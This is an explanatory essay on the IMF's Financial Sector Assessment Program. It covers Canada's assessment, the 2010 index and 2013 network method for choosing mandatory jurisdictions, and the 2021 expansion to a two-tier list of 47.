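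Non-bank firms need separate tests because the same shock affects them differently. Higher interest rates hurt a bank's borrowers, but they reduce the present value of what a life insurer owes its customers. In the adverse scenario, the typical Canadian life insurer's solvency ratio therefore rose from 136 to 168 percent at first, then fell to 121 percent by the third year as rates came back down. No insurer dropped below the legal threshold. Pension plans also held up fairly well, although more than a quarter would have had a deficit in the third year.

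The team also tested whether these firms could raise cash quickly. Pension plans and insurers use derivatives to protect against changes in interest rates and currencies, and they have to hand over cash or securities when those derivatives lose value. A sudden rise of 1.5 percentage points in short-term rates, combined with a fall in the Canadian dollar, would have cost 19 pension plans and three life insurers about 32 billion Canadian dollars within days. They had enough liquid assets and credit lines to pay.

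The team reviewed the rules for investment funds, whose assets exceed Canada's GDP, but did not put the funds through the adverse scenario. It recommended that the regulators strengthen stress testing in that sector. The team also analyzed wildfire risk, a climate risk that no earlier assessment under the program had analyzed. It found that banks' mortgage losses could be considerable in the most severe cases, but the data were limited and the results depended heavily on the assumptions.

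Portugal's recent assessment had a similar set of tests. The IMF's *Portugal* (2026) covers solvency, liquidity, weak points in particular sectors, and interconnectedness.

### Oversight and safety nets in Canada

In a voluntary standards assessment, the team graded Canada's federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), against the Basel principles. In a 2019 IMF survey, 60 percent of national authorities counted such standards assessments among the most useful parts of a stability assessment.

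The team found OSFI's supervision sound but not intrusive enough. The office had been doing fewer detailed reviews of individual banks, partly for lack of staff, and its fines were too small to deter anyone. Only five people handled all its work on the banks' internal models, which large banks use to calculate their risk-weighted assets. If a model understates the risk, the bank's capital ratio looks better than it should, both before and after the stress test.

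Many of the other weaknesses came from the division of power between the federal government and the provinces. Federal and provincial supervisors face legal barriers to sharing confidential information, and no institution is responsible for deciding how to respond to a risk that affects them all. Québec had almost no framework for supervising insurance groups as a whole.

On safety nets, the team found that deposit insurance of 100,000 Canadian dollars covered about 95 percent of accounts, though small businesses often hold more. Canada had a well-developed system for winding up failed banks but none for insurers. The Bank of Canada was not equipped to make emergency loans in foreign currency, which was a weakness because Canadian banks raise much of their money in the United States.

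The stability report contains 24 key recommendations, each with a deadline and the agencies responsible for it. Four of them call for action within a year:

- OSFI should review banks more often and in more depth.
- Federal and provincial authorities should agree on how to manage a cyberattack that affects the whole financial system.
- The authorities should study cross-border money laundering more closely.
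- Supervision against money laundering should be stricter, with larger penalties.

Most of the other recommendations have deadlines of one to three years. They include giving supervisors control over their own budgets, removing barriers to sharing information, and setting up a way to make joint decisions on system-wide risks. The longest deadlines, three to five years, are for measures such as a regime for failed insurers.

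The authorities agreed with most of the risk analysis and objected mainly to the proposals on institutions. They said the recommendations on budgets and independence were not feasible in a parliamentary system where ministers answer for the agencies, and that a joint decision-making body was not practical under the federal division of powers. The IMF had already suggested such a body in 2019. The team was right that a slow response could do harm in a crisis, but the authorities also had a point. The team was asking a federation to rearrange powers that its constitution divides, and visiting economists have little influence over that.

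### Staff, cost and data

The Canadian assessment took 16 IMF staff and three outside experts, not counting technical and administrative support. In 2021 the IMF was carrying out 12 to 14 assessments a year, which used about 3 percent of its direct spending, or roughly a quarter of one percent each on average.

Assessments of large and complex financial systems cost more than average, and most systems on the mandatory list are large and complex. Assessors need a separate model and specialists for each additional kind of firm, as they did for insurers and pension funds in Canada. They also have more meetings to hold and another set of laws to read when a country has an additional regulator.

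Much of the effort goes into getting data and making them usable. In Canada, OSFI and Québec's regulator supplied the banks' confidential returns and records of individual mortgages. The Bank of Canada provided figures on what the big banks owed one another, and the pension plans and insurers reported their own exposures for the test of sudden cash demands. The datasets categorized loans differently, so the team had to make assumptions to match them.

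The team had no access to the household surveys, credit bureau records or tax data that the Bank of Canada could use. The Bank ran its own model on these data and gave the team the resulting default rates for comparison. Confidentiality also limited what the team could publish. For example, it mapped the wildfire risk to Desjardins's mortgages but left the map out of the report.

IMF staff tried remote missions during the pandemic and considered them less effective than visits, partly because it was hard to share confidential data and have sensitive conversations remotely.

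Other gaps exist because the country's own regulators lack the data. The team described foreign hedge funds in Canada's funding markets as a significant "blind spot" for the authorities, and information on non-bank firms was incomplete and scattered among agencies. The IMF can recommend that a government collect such data, but it must run its tests without them until the government does.

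## Systemic importance and the first list of 25

The IMF could not have examined every member as closely as it examined Canada. Assessing all 187 members every five years would have required about 37 assessments a year, roughly three times its pace in 2021. Staff therefore wrote a rule under which the IMF selects the financial sectors whose failure would do the most damage abroad, regardless of how likely they are to fail.

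### Criteria written for banks and markets

The rule grew out of a request the G20 leaders made in April 2009, when they asked the IMF and the FSB for guidelines on how national authorities can tell whether a bank, market or financial instrument is systemically important. Governments had just decided in a hurry which failing firms to rescue, and most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. That autumn the IMF, the FSB and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) jointly produced *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009).

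The three bodies define systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. Under this definition, a collapse in share prices that makes households poorer and reduces their spending is not systemic in itself, but it becomes systemic if it also weakens banks so much that they cut their lending.

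To judge how important an institution or market is, they propose three criteria:

- **Size** is the volume of financial services it provides.
- **Interconnectedness** is the extent of its links with other institutions and markets.
- **Substitutability** is the extent to which others could provide the same services if it failed.

A large bank is usually systemically important because of its size and its links to other institutions. A clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, can be systemically important even if it is small, because those firms would have no immediate substitute if it failed.

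In setting out these criteria, the IMF, BIS and FSB cautioned that importance is a matter of degree, so drawing a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic requires a good deal of judgment. They added that importance changes with the state of the economy, because in bad times the failure of a fairly minor firm can set off a general loss of confidence. The background paper to the report, the FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions* (2009), records that six of the countries surveyed declined to rank the factors that make a firm systemic, partly for this reason.

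The paper also recommended that assessors look beyond the three criteria to financial vulnerabilities, such as heavy borrowing or dependence on short-term funding, and to how well the country's institutions could handle a failure.

### From firms to whole countries

In 2010, IMF staff used this framework to compare national financial sectors, although it was not designed for that purpose. They kept interconnectedness and size, which they called the main component of systemic importance. They dropped substitutability and left out the two further considerations.

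The IMF gave two reasons for dropping substitutability. It is difficult to measure how unique a bank's or market's services are. More importantly, staff wrote, the concept may not be relevant to an entire financial sector. A company whose bank fails can look for another bank, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the rest of the world to replace France's entire financial sector.

The measurement problem is real, but the second reason is weaker for the United States. During the 2008 crisis, banks in Europe and Asia urgently needed dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Federal Reserve offered dollar credit lines to 14 foreign central banks, though not all of them borrowed. No other country could have filled that role, which looks like low substitutability at the level of a whole financial system. One could reply that the dollar and the Federal Reserve were unique,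 rather than American banks. Either way, omitting substitutability did not affect who had to be assessed, since the United States easily made the list on the other two criteria.

One practical reason to leave out vulnerability and crisis readiness is that a stability assessment examines both, so the IMF would have to assess a country fairly thoroughly before deciding whether to assess it. However, rough indicators of vulnerability exist for most countries, and some directors thought staff should use them.

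### The index of 2010

IMF staff selected the jurisdictions in three stages, which they explained in a background paper to their proposal, *Integrating Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2010). According to the IMF's later summary, the selection relied mainly on two indices, one of size and one of interconnectedness, which staff combined into a composite index to identify the 25 jurisdictions.

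Staff compared the size of each financial sector with its country's output, which favors places like Luxembourg and Hong Kong, where the banks are huge relative to the economy. They also measured each sector's weight in the global financial system, both in absolute terms and scaled by the country's share of world GDP, which favors large economies.

Interconnectedness was meant to capture the risk that trouble in one financial sector would severely affect others, directly or indirectly. For the network analysis, staff drew on von Peter's 2007 BIS article on international banking centers and Kubelec and Sá's 2010 Bank of England paper on who holds claims on whom.

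The calculation covered 191 jurisdictions, the whole membership plus four territories, and used figures for 2008. The data came mainly from five collections:

- BIS statistics
- the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*
- the IMF's *International Financial Statistics*
- an IMF survey of cross-border holdings of shares and bonds
- United Nations data on foreign direct investment

Staff wanted to apply the same criteria to every member, so they could use only data available for the whole membership, which limited the index to fairly coarse measures. Supervisors in London or New York had much better information on their own banks, but nothing comparable existed for most other jurisdictions. Because the index used no confidential figures, a country could not improve its position by withholding them, which was an advantage for a rule that governments were supposed to accept.

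Several euro area countries also ranked high because staff counted lending between them as cross-border, although they share a currency. A loan from a French bank to a Belgian one counted as a cross-border link, while a loan from New York to California was domestic and added nothing to the American score. The IMF justified this treatment on the grounds that national authorities still had some independence, that a shock passing between euro countries could destabilize each of them and the area as a whole, and that Europe had no comprehensive arrangements for winding up a bank that operated in several countries.

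That seems right for 2010, because the links inside the euro area could clearly carry a crisis from one country to another, which is the risk the index was meant to measure. When the Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis got into trouble in 2008, the governments concerned split it along national lines.

The IMF still reprints the 2010 selection paragraphs beneath the current text of the decision, which can mislead readers because those paragraphs describe the original method. The Board replaced that method in 2013 with one based on identifying the core of several financial networks.

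### How the largest sector came third

The United Kingdom had the highest composite rank. The United States ranked first in size but third overall, which the IMF attributed to its relatively fewer cross-border connections. Much of American finance is domestic lending, while foreign banks use London to do business with one another.

Suppose, for example, a composite index gives size a weight of 0.6 and links a weight of 0.4, and three countries have the scores below. All of these numbers are invented.

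| Country | Size | Links | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 + 16 = 76 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 42 + 40 = 82 |
| C | 65 | 95 | 39 + 38 = 77 |

Country A has by far the largest financial sector but ranks third. It gains 18 points over B because of its size but loses 24 because it has fewer links.

The order depends heavily on the weights. With the same data, A overtakes C if the weight on size rises from 0.6 to 0.62, and overtakes B to come first once the weight passes two-thirds. Anyone who builds a composite index of this kind has to judge how much size matters compared with links, and there is no obviously correct answer.

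The order at the top of the list hardly mattered for the IMF's purposes, because every listed jurisdiction had the same duty at the same interval. The United States ranked third, but its obligation would have been the same had it ranked first. The weights mattered in practice only near the cutoff, where a slightly different formula might have replaced one moderately important financial center with another. The 2009 guidance had warned about sharp dividing lines of this kind, but a mandatory rule requires a cutoff.

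### The 25 jurisdictions

Fifteen of the 25 were G20 members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten were Austria, Belgium, Hong Kong, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

The list left out four G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) but included Luxembourg, which had about half a million people. ThinkAdvisor's *IMF to Require Financial Check Up for 25 Countries* (2010) reported that the criteria were not supposed to reflect a country's broader economic or political importance. A country's share of world GDP did, however, enter the measure of size. Still, the method did not reproduce the membership of an existing group of countries, as the IMF evaluators' 2006 working list partly had.

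According to the IMF, the 25 jurisdictions covered almost 90 percent of the global financial system and about 80 percent of global economic activity. Finance is so concentrated that the IMF could cover this much of it with only 13 percent of the jurisdictions in the sample, leaving out the other 166.

The Managing Director determined the list, and the directors "took note" of it. The IMF reported that most directors found the criteria relevant, clear and transparent, though in need of periodic review. Coverage of 90 percent is a good answer to the complaint that the voluntary program had missed the biggest systems, though the next crisis could still start in the remaining 10 percent.

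### Damage and likelihood

At the 2010 meeting a few directors said that the method would be better if it included risk and vulnerabilities, and a few made a similar point in December 2013, when the Board reviewed the list. According to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2013), some directors also worried that the revised method left out certain countries that had been through a banking or financial crisis since 2008. The summary names no countries, but Iceland, Cyprus and Greece all fit that description. Some directors also wanted staff to be able to use their judgment about unlisted jurisdictions that might endanger the global system.

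The disagreement turns on the difference between how much damage a crisis would do and how likely it is to happen. The IMF compares this with a distinction that banks make between the loss they would suffer if a borrower defaulted and the probability that the borrower will default. In a stress test, assessors multiply the two together. The same could be done for countries:

expected harm abroad = probability of a crisis × damage abroad if it happens.

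The IMF's rule is based only on the damage a crisis would do, not on how likely the crisis is. Suppose a crisis in one hypothetical country would cost the rest of the world $2,000 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, while a crisis in another would cost $100 billion and has a 20 percent chance. The expected harm is $20 billion a year in both cases, so someone who wanted to reduce expected harm would, other things equal, give the two countries the same attention. The IMF's rule would list the first and very possibly omit the second.

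The argument for choosing countries only by the damage a crisis would do is that nobody is good at estimating how likely a crisis is. The IMF's team misread the American economy as late as June 2008. If the IMF had chosen countries in 2007 by how likely a crisis seemed, the United States might well have ranked low. A list based on size and links would have included it whatever forecasters expected. This argument seems decisive for the very largest financial systems, where a crisis would do so much damage that even a small probability justifies an assessment every five years.

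The argument is less convincing lower in the ranking, where potential damage alone does not determine which countries belong on the list and even an imperfect measure of risk could help to choose between similar ones. Directors who wanted the method to include vulnerability could have been asking for an additional route onto the list, not a replacement for size.

### What happened in Iceland, Cyprus and Greece

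At the end of 2007, the assets of Iceland's three big banks were around nine times the country's annual output. All three failed within a few days in October 2008. More than 300,000 savers in Britain and over 100,000 in the Netherlands had money in online accounts at one of them, and foreign creditors lost tens of billions of dollars. The collapse was a disaster for Iceland, but no large foreign bank failed because of it. Judged by the damage abroad, Iceland does not obviously belong among the top 25. The 2010 index also used 2008 figures, and the banks had collapsed before the end of that year.

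Cyprus had a similar problem. Its banks were several times the size of its economy and had bought a lot of Greek government debt. The restructuring of that debt in 2012 cost them about €4.5 billion, nearly a quarter of Cypriot GDP. In March 2013 the government closed the banks for almost two weeks, wound up the second largest, and converted 47.5 percent of uninsured deposits at the largest into shares. This caused worry in other countries, but depositors there mostly left their money in their banks. Nine months later the IMF left Cyprus off its revised list, which was probably also right under its criterion.

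Greece is much harder to explain by the rule. It produced only about 2.5 percent of the euro area's output, and the IMF did not list it in September 2010, less than five months after the country received a €110 billion rescue loan from the IMF and European governments. Yet fear of a Greek default raised borrowing costs in Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy and at times made investors doubt that the euro would survive. The Cypriot banks' losses came directly from Greece.

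The crisis started in the Greek government's budget, and the ordinary Article IV consultation already covered public finances. The index measures financial sectors, and a stability assessment would have examined the banks, so the list can fairly be defended on the grounds that budget problems were outside the tool's purpose. But the harm reached other countries largely through financial markets, and the index gave little warning of it. According to the 2009 guidance, a relatively unimportant part of the system can trigger a general loss of confidence in a weak economy. An index built on size and links for a single year cannot easily detect that risk.

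The IMF paid attention to all three countries once their crises had begun, lending to them on conditions far stricter than anything a listed country has to accept. Their omission from the list mattered mainly in the years before.

### The staff's three objections

In its 2021 review, the IMF explained why staff did not want to select countries by "cyclical risk", meaning the likelihood of a shock, which rises and falls with the financial cycle. An assessment takes a long time to prepare, carry out and discuss. A list based on cyclical risk would also change often, which would make it hard to manage and explain, and publicly naming a country as high-risk could alarm financial markets.

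The figures support the objection about time. From 2014 to 2019, countries that volunteered waited about 12 months on average between their request and the start of scoping. If the assessment then takes as long as Canada's did, about two years pass between choosing a country and presenting the report to the Board. Investors were worried about Icelandic banks by the spring of 2008, about six months before the banks failed. Greece announced in October 2009 that its deficit was far larger than previously reported, and needed a rescue by the following April. Ireland was on the first list and asked for a rescue eight weeks after the IMF published that list. Cyprus is the exception, because it lost access to the bond market in mid-2011, almost two years before its banks closed.

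But trouble was already obvious by these dates, and some vulnerabilities build up slowly. The assets of Iceland's banks grew from less than twice GDP in 2003 to around nine times GDP in 2007. If the IMF had selected countries on such signs, it would have had time to act. The objection holds against selecting countries by the financial cycle, but it is much weaker against using the slower vulnerabilities in the 2009 guidance, such as heavy borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. Staff answered a narrower proposal than the one some directors seem to have had in mind.

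Slow indicators also produce false alarms. Luxembourg's banks were even larger relative to its economy than Iceland's, but they did not collapse in the same way. Selecting a country for assessment does not guarantee a useful result either. Iceland's report came out two months before its banks failed, so putting the country on a mandatory list would have added little that year.

The IMF could easily keep the list from changing constantly by updating it only at periodic reviews, as it already does, and keeping every country on it for at least one full cycle. But this would make the first problem worse. The reviews came in 2010, 2013 and 2021, the first four months after the Greek rescue and the second nine months after the Cypriot banks closed. A list stable enough to run a five-year program will often be too slow to catch a country that is getting into difficulty, so the staff's reasoning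 holds up quite well on this point.

Alarm in the markets is the hardest of the three to test, because we can't know how investors would have reacted in 2007 if Iceland had been on a public list of dangerous countries. By the spring of 2008, investors might have learned little from the announcement, because they were already charging far more to insure Icelandic banks' debt than that of most other European banks. A year or two earlier, it could have been news to them, and because the banks depended on foreign lenders, the resulting scare might have caused the crisis the IMF was trying to prevent.

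Even if vulnerability were combined with other factors in a composite score, a small country's place on the list would still show that it was considered vulnerable. If Cyprus had appeared on a list with Germany and Japan, everyone would have understood that its size was not the reason. Under the existing rule, inclusion is, if anything, flattering to a financial center, so governments have little reason to oppose it. They would probably oppose being listed as likely to suffer a crisis, and they could dispute the underlying estimates with some justification.

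The IMF does consider vulnerability when it sets priorities among countries that volunteer. In a survey for the 2021 review, 97 percent of national authorities considered external weaknesses or financial vulnerabilities relevant to setting these priorities, a larger share than for systemic importance. Choosing among volunteers avoids a public warning, but a small country with fragile banks can still avoid assessment by not volunteering.

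The IMF relies mainly on the yearly consultation for risks that move faster than a five-year cycle. It found that consultation reports often cited a stability assessment in the year it took place but did so much less the year after, partly because the assessment's risk analysis quickly went out of date. It also found that the yearly reports analyzed systemic risk in more depth when a recent assessment was available. A vulnerable country that stays off the list and does not volunteer for an assessment is therefore likely to get a less thorough yearly review as well.

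Greece joined the list in May 2021, nearly three years after its last European loan program ended. Portugal, another euro country that had needed a rescue, joined at the same time. Staff had not changed their minds about vulnerability, but they had run the network method on newer data, and Greece's links with other financial sectors were now strong enough to qualify.

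## The network method and the growth of the list to 47

The IMF used the composite index of 2010 for only one list. On 6 December 2013, the Executive Board replaced it with a method in which staff map the links between the world's financial sectors and look for the densely linked group at the center. The first run produced a list of 29 jurisdictions. In 2021 staff ran a revised version with a strict setting and a loose one, and the list grew to 47.

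### Why staff turned to networks

In 2010 IMF staff scored each financial sector on its size and its links abroad, measuring the links mostly through bank lending. By 2013, when the first round of mandatory assessments was nearly over, the crises of 2008 and of the euro area had shown how much this measure could miss. If a large American bank fails, a German insurer that owns its bonds loses money even if no German bank has lent to it. A Danish pension fund that owns shares only in other banks may also lose money, because frightened investors sell bank shares everywhere. The IMF (2014) reported that directors wanted the method to cover these other channels, including the spread of falling prices from one financial sector to another.

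A score also shows little about where a country's links lead. Two countries might each have five foreign partners of equal weight. If the first country's partners deal with hardly anyone else, losses there mostly stop with them, but if the second country's partners all lend to one another, losses can travel around the group and come back. An index that adds up links would rate the two countries equally. The IMF wanted a method that also took account of the partners' own links.

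IMF staff presented the new method to the Board in *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2013), dated 18 November, less than three weeks before the meeting.

### How staff find the core

Staff build four networks, in which each point is a jurisdiction and each link has a strength:

- **Bank claims:** what banks in one jurisdiction have lent to another, from BIS statistics
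- **Debt securities:** cross-border holdings of bonds, from the IMF's survey of portfolio investment
- **Equities:** cross-border holdings of shares, from the same survey
- **Stock returns:** how closely two national stock markets move together

The networks of loans, bonds and shares record direct links, where someone in one country has a claim on someone in another. Staff use stock returns to detect indirect links, such as those between two banking systems that have never dealt with each other but have lent to the same kinds of borrower.

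Staff then weight the links by the size of the economies they connect, so a link between two large economies counts for more than a similar link between two small ones. Size had its own index in 2010 but now enters the calculation only through these weights.

French banks lend to Italy and Italian banks lend to France, usually in different amounts, but the procedure needs a single link or none between each pair of countries. Chan-Lau (2018), in *Systemic centrality and systemic communities in financial networks*, uses the IMF's method as an example and explains that an analyst can replace the two amounts with their average. The choice of average can determine whether the link is kept. If the claims are 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the arithmetic mean is 2.5, the geometric mean is 2 and the harmonic mean is 1.6, so a threshold of 1.75 would remove the link only under the harmonic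 mean.

Staff then set a threshold and count only the links that are at least that strong. Without this step, almost every financial sector would be linked to almost every other, and the core would cover the whole world. Chan-Lau had the same problem with a network of 275 financial firms in which every firm affected every other. He kept only about one percent of the links, and 262 firms still had at least one.

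To find the core of what remains, staff use the clique percolation method, which physicists developed to find overlapping groups in networks of all kinds, including scientists who write papers together and proteins that interact in a cell. Palla, Derényi, Farkas and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Uncovering the overlapping community structure of complex networks in nature and society*. A clique is a group in which every member has a link with every other member. The analyst chooses a clique size, *k*, and proceeds as follows:

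1. Find every clique of *k* members.
2. Join two cliques if they have *k* − 1 members in common.
3. Repeat until no more cliques can join.

Two cliques of three therefore merge if they share two members, but remain separate, overlapping groups if they share only one.

The IMF favors cliques because a shock to any member can reach all the others directly. A country with many strong links belongs in the core only if its partners also have strong links with one another.

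Staff repeat the procedure for each of the four networks and list every jurisdiction that belongs to the core of at least one. Under the 2010 index, a low score for links could offset a high score for size, which is why the world's largest financial sector ranked third. The new rule does not allow this offsetting. It also does not rank countries, because clique percolation only sorts them into members and non-members.

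### A worked example

Take six imaginary countries and a clique size of three, so that every clique is a triangle.

| Pairs of countries | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| AB, AC, BC, BD, CD, AF | above 1.5 |
| CE, DE | 0.7 |
| All other pairs | no link |

At a threshold of 1.5, only the six strong links remain. They form two triangles, ABC and BCD, which share B and C and so merge into a core of A, B, C and D. Countries A and D have no link with each other, but both belong to the core because trouble in one can reach the other through B or C.

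If the threshold falls to 0.6, the links CE and DE also remain. With CD, they form a new triangle, CDE. It shares C and D with the triangle BCD, so country E joins the core.

Country F stays out at both thresholds. Its link with A is strong, but F has no other link and so belongs to no triangle.

Lowering the threshold can only enlarge a core of this kind. Every link that survived the higher threshold also survives the lower one, so every old triangle is still there. The clique size has a much less gentle effect:

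| Clique size | Core at a threshold of 1.5 | Core at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, F | all six countries |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | none | none |

F joins the core if the clique size is two, because any strong link is then enough. With a clique size of four there is no core, because no four of these countries are all linked to one another.

There is an argument for including F. Chan-Lau describes a similar case, a firm with only one neighbor, on which it has three times as much effect as the best-connected firm in the network has on any of its neighbors. He calls such a firm too important to fail within its small community. If F's collapse would ruin A, and A is in the core, then F is a danger to the whole core. This might apply to New Zealand, which the IMF did not list in 2013, because Australian groups own its four largest banks. One reply is that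 the stress test in an assessment of A should reveal its banks' exposure to F. That would protect A, but nobody would have looked closely at how F supervises its own banks.

Chan-Lau also points out that the method loses information by ignoring the direction and strength of the surviving links. A link just above the threshold counts as much as one twenty times stronger. The method also treats a country that owes a great deal the same as one that is owed a great deal, although it is the debtor's failure that causes losses abroad. Ignoring direction is probably less serious than it looks, because a creditor in trouble can hurt other countries by calling in its loans. Ignoring strength matters more, because it makes the choice of threshold so important.

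### Clique size and thresholds

Staff published their thresholds in the 2021 review. The higher threshold for bank claims, for example, was 1.75 percent. The review does not give the clique size or specify what the thresholds are percentages of. For further detail, staff cite a background note for a technical briefing of the Board in September 2019.

The higher threshold for stock returns was 3 percent. Staff presumably apply it after weighting for size, because national stock markets usually have correlations far above 0.03, and applying the threshold to the raw figures would delete very few links. If, for example, they multiplied each correlation by the pair's weight in world output, a correlation of 0.6 and a weight of 6 percent would give 3.6 percent, and the link would survive. With a weight of 4 percent, the result would be 2.4 percent, and the link would be deleted.

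Small changes in a threshold can matter a great deal. Derényi, Palla and Vicsek (2005), in *Clique percolation in random networks*, worked out when scattered cliques suddenly merge into one giant cluster. For triangles in a network with links placed at random, this happens at about

share of pairs with a link = 1 ÷ √(2 × number of points).

The critical share is about 16 percent in a network of 20 points and about 7 percent in a network of 100. As the share of links rises past this level, the network changes abruptly from having a few small clusters to having one that contains most of the triangles. Links between countries are far from random, so these figures do not apply to finance, but the change there may also be abrupt.

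*The critical point of k-clique percolation in the Erdos-Renyi graph* gives the standard advice for finding communities, which is to set the threshold close to the critical point, because a much higher threshold leaves only fragments and a much lower one merges everything. In 2021, IMF staff instead aimed to keep the strict list at about 30 jurisdictions, and the IMF describes the thresholds as an expression of "risk tolerance". The length of the list is therefore a policy choice, and the network analysis mainly determines which countries are on it.

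### The list of 29

The 2013 method kept all 25 of the original jurisdictions and added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland. The IMF published no country-by-country explanation, but the three Nordic countries were probably added because of their dense links with one another and with Sweden, which was already on the list. A few large banking groups operate across all four countries, so the four are close to a textbook clique. Because of these links, the IMF has tried to schedule the Nordic assessments within about two years of one another.

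The new list includes all 25 jurisdictions from the old one, which is mildly reassuring. Staff could choose thresholds that gave a list of roughly the right length, but they could not easily have kept all 25 if the two methods had produced very different results. The jurisdictions near the 2010 cutoff, whose places had seemed to depend on the index's arbitrary weights, also qualified under quite different rules.

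According to IMF figures, the 29 jurisdictions held an average of 95.3 percent of the world's financial assets from 2015 to 2019, so later additions to the list could raise that share by at most 4.7 percentage points.

### Averages, derivatives and a second threshold

The next review reached the Board on 12 May 2021. Staff first ran the 2013 method unchanged on end-2019 data and obtained a similar list. They also compared the results with an index modeled on the one the FSB uses to identify the world's most important banks and concluded that the list was robust. They then proposed two adjustments to the data.

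The first was to use the average of the latest five years instead of the latest year. This keeps a country from joining or leaving the list because of one unusual year, but it also delays the listing of a country whose links are growing fast. Suppose the strength of a link over five years is 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4. The latest figure is well above a threshold of 1.75, but the average is 1.6, so staff would delete the link. The country might then have to wait for the next review to be listed, and reviews are at least several years apart. Averaging suits a list meant to reflect the lasting structure of world finance, but it makes the list even less suitable for catching a sudden boom.

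Staff also stopped using derivatives to weight the links. They had included derivatives in 2013 as a sign of complexity, which was not one of the Board's two criteria. The IMF found that the derivatives figures tended to favor financial centers over emerging economies. The BIS data assign a contract to the parent bank's home country, so a contract signed by the London subsidiary of an American bank counts as American. Staff now weight links only by GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and makes an economy such as Indonesia's look much larger than it does at market exchange rates.

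The more important change was to run the method twice, with a higher and a lower set of thresholds:

| Network | Threshold for the five-year tier (percent) | Threshold for the ten-year tier (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank claims | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Debt securities | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Equities | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Stock-return correlation | 3.00 | 2.10 |

Under the IMF's published text of the decision, every jurisdiction that belongs to a core at the lower thresholds has a systemically important financial sector. Those that also belong at the higher thresholds need an assessment every five years, and the rest need one every ten. In the example above, with thresholds of 1.5 and 0.6, countries A to D would be in the five-year tier, E would be in the ten-year tier and F would be in neither.

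### The 47 jurisdictions

| Tier | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Five-year tier (32) | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
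| Ten-year tier (15) | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Malaysia, New Zealand, Peru, the Philippines, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates |

Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia joined the five-year tier in 2021. Poland moved down to the ten-year tier, where the other 14 members were all new to the list. No jurisdiction has left the list. With Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa on it, the list now includes all 19 G20 countries.

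The IMF's summary web page, *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*, gives 33 jurisdictions for the five-year tier and 15 for the ten-year tier. These add up to 48, but the page gives a total of 47. The review's table names 32 for the five-year tier, and IMF staff left that number unchanged when they corrected other errors in the table the day before the Board met. The extra entry in the web page's count may be the euro area, which has its own assessment every five years without being a jurisdiction on the list, or it may be a mistake.

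For most of the 18 newcomers, the obligation changed little. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa already had assessments about every five years because of their G20 commitments, and several others had them about every ten. The IMF counted only five newcomers that had gone more than ten years without an assessment: Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovakia and the United Arab Emirates.

These are the countries where the larger list could make a real difference. Slovakia's previous assessment was in 2007, and under the rule on deadlines it could have waited until at least 2031, 24 years later, for the next one. Instead, the program's main web page, the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, includes Slovakia's first assessment under the ten-year cycle among those for 2025. The IMF concluded Portugal's assessment in June 2026, about five years after adding the country to the list.

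### Is ten years too long?

In the IMF's survey of those affected, 47 percent of respondents preferred the two-tier arrangement, a mixture of five-year and ten-year intervals, while 41 percent wanted to keep five years for everyone on the list. Support for a uniform five years was stronger among jurisdictions already on the list.

Some directors thought staff should have gone further. In *Statement by Mr. Trabinski, Mr. Peter, and Ms. Wehrle on FSAP Review*, Trabinski, Peter and Wehrle (2021) wanted a wider range of intervals, matched more closely to risk. They asked staff to monitor whether ten years was adequate and suggested that seven or eight might be better for some countries. Their office represented a group of members that included Poland, whose interval the IMF was then doubling.

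A banking boom and collapse as fast as Iceland's would fit easily between two assessments in the ten-year tier. The IMF says the intervals are minimum frequencies, and that staff may assess a country earlier if there is a reason and they have the resources. But an earlier assessment depends largely on the country's own request, which a government hiding a problem is unlikely to make. The IMF also ranks these requests alongside those from countries whose assessments are voluntary.

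Still, most of these countries would otherwise have had no obligation at all. A ten-year rule would do little to catch a boom, but it prevents gaps like Slovakia's from recurring indefinitely. Actual intervals can also be longer than the tiers suggest. According to Trabinski and colleagues, the pandemic in effect gave every listed jurisdiction an extra year.

### Room for judgment

Most directors regarded the network method as a substantial improvement that was still, in the IMF's words, "rules-based, data-driven, and transparent". A few thought it was complicated and less transparent than the index it replaced, and others asked in 2013 for room to use judgment about unlisted jurisdictions.

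Country F illustrates the case for judgment. An experienced economist looking at that network would at least ask how badly A would suffer if F failed, which the formula cannot take into account. A small country may also host a single clearing house or fund industry on which others depend, without having the web of strong links that would put it in a core.

On the other hand, discretion over single countries would invite pressure from them. If the Managing Director could add a country on judgment, a powerful government might expect to be left out on judgment too. Under the existing rule, the staff can point to a calculation they applied to every country. That protection seems worth missing a few awkward cases like F, particularly since the IMF can still encourage an unlisted country to volunteer.

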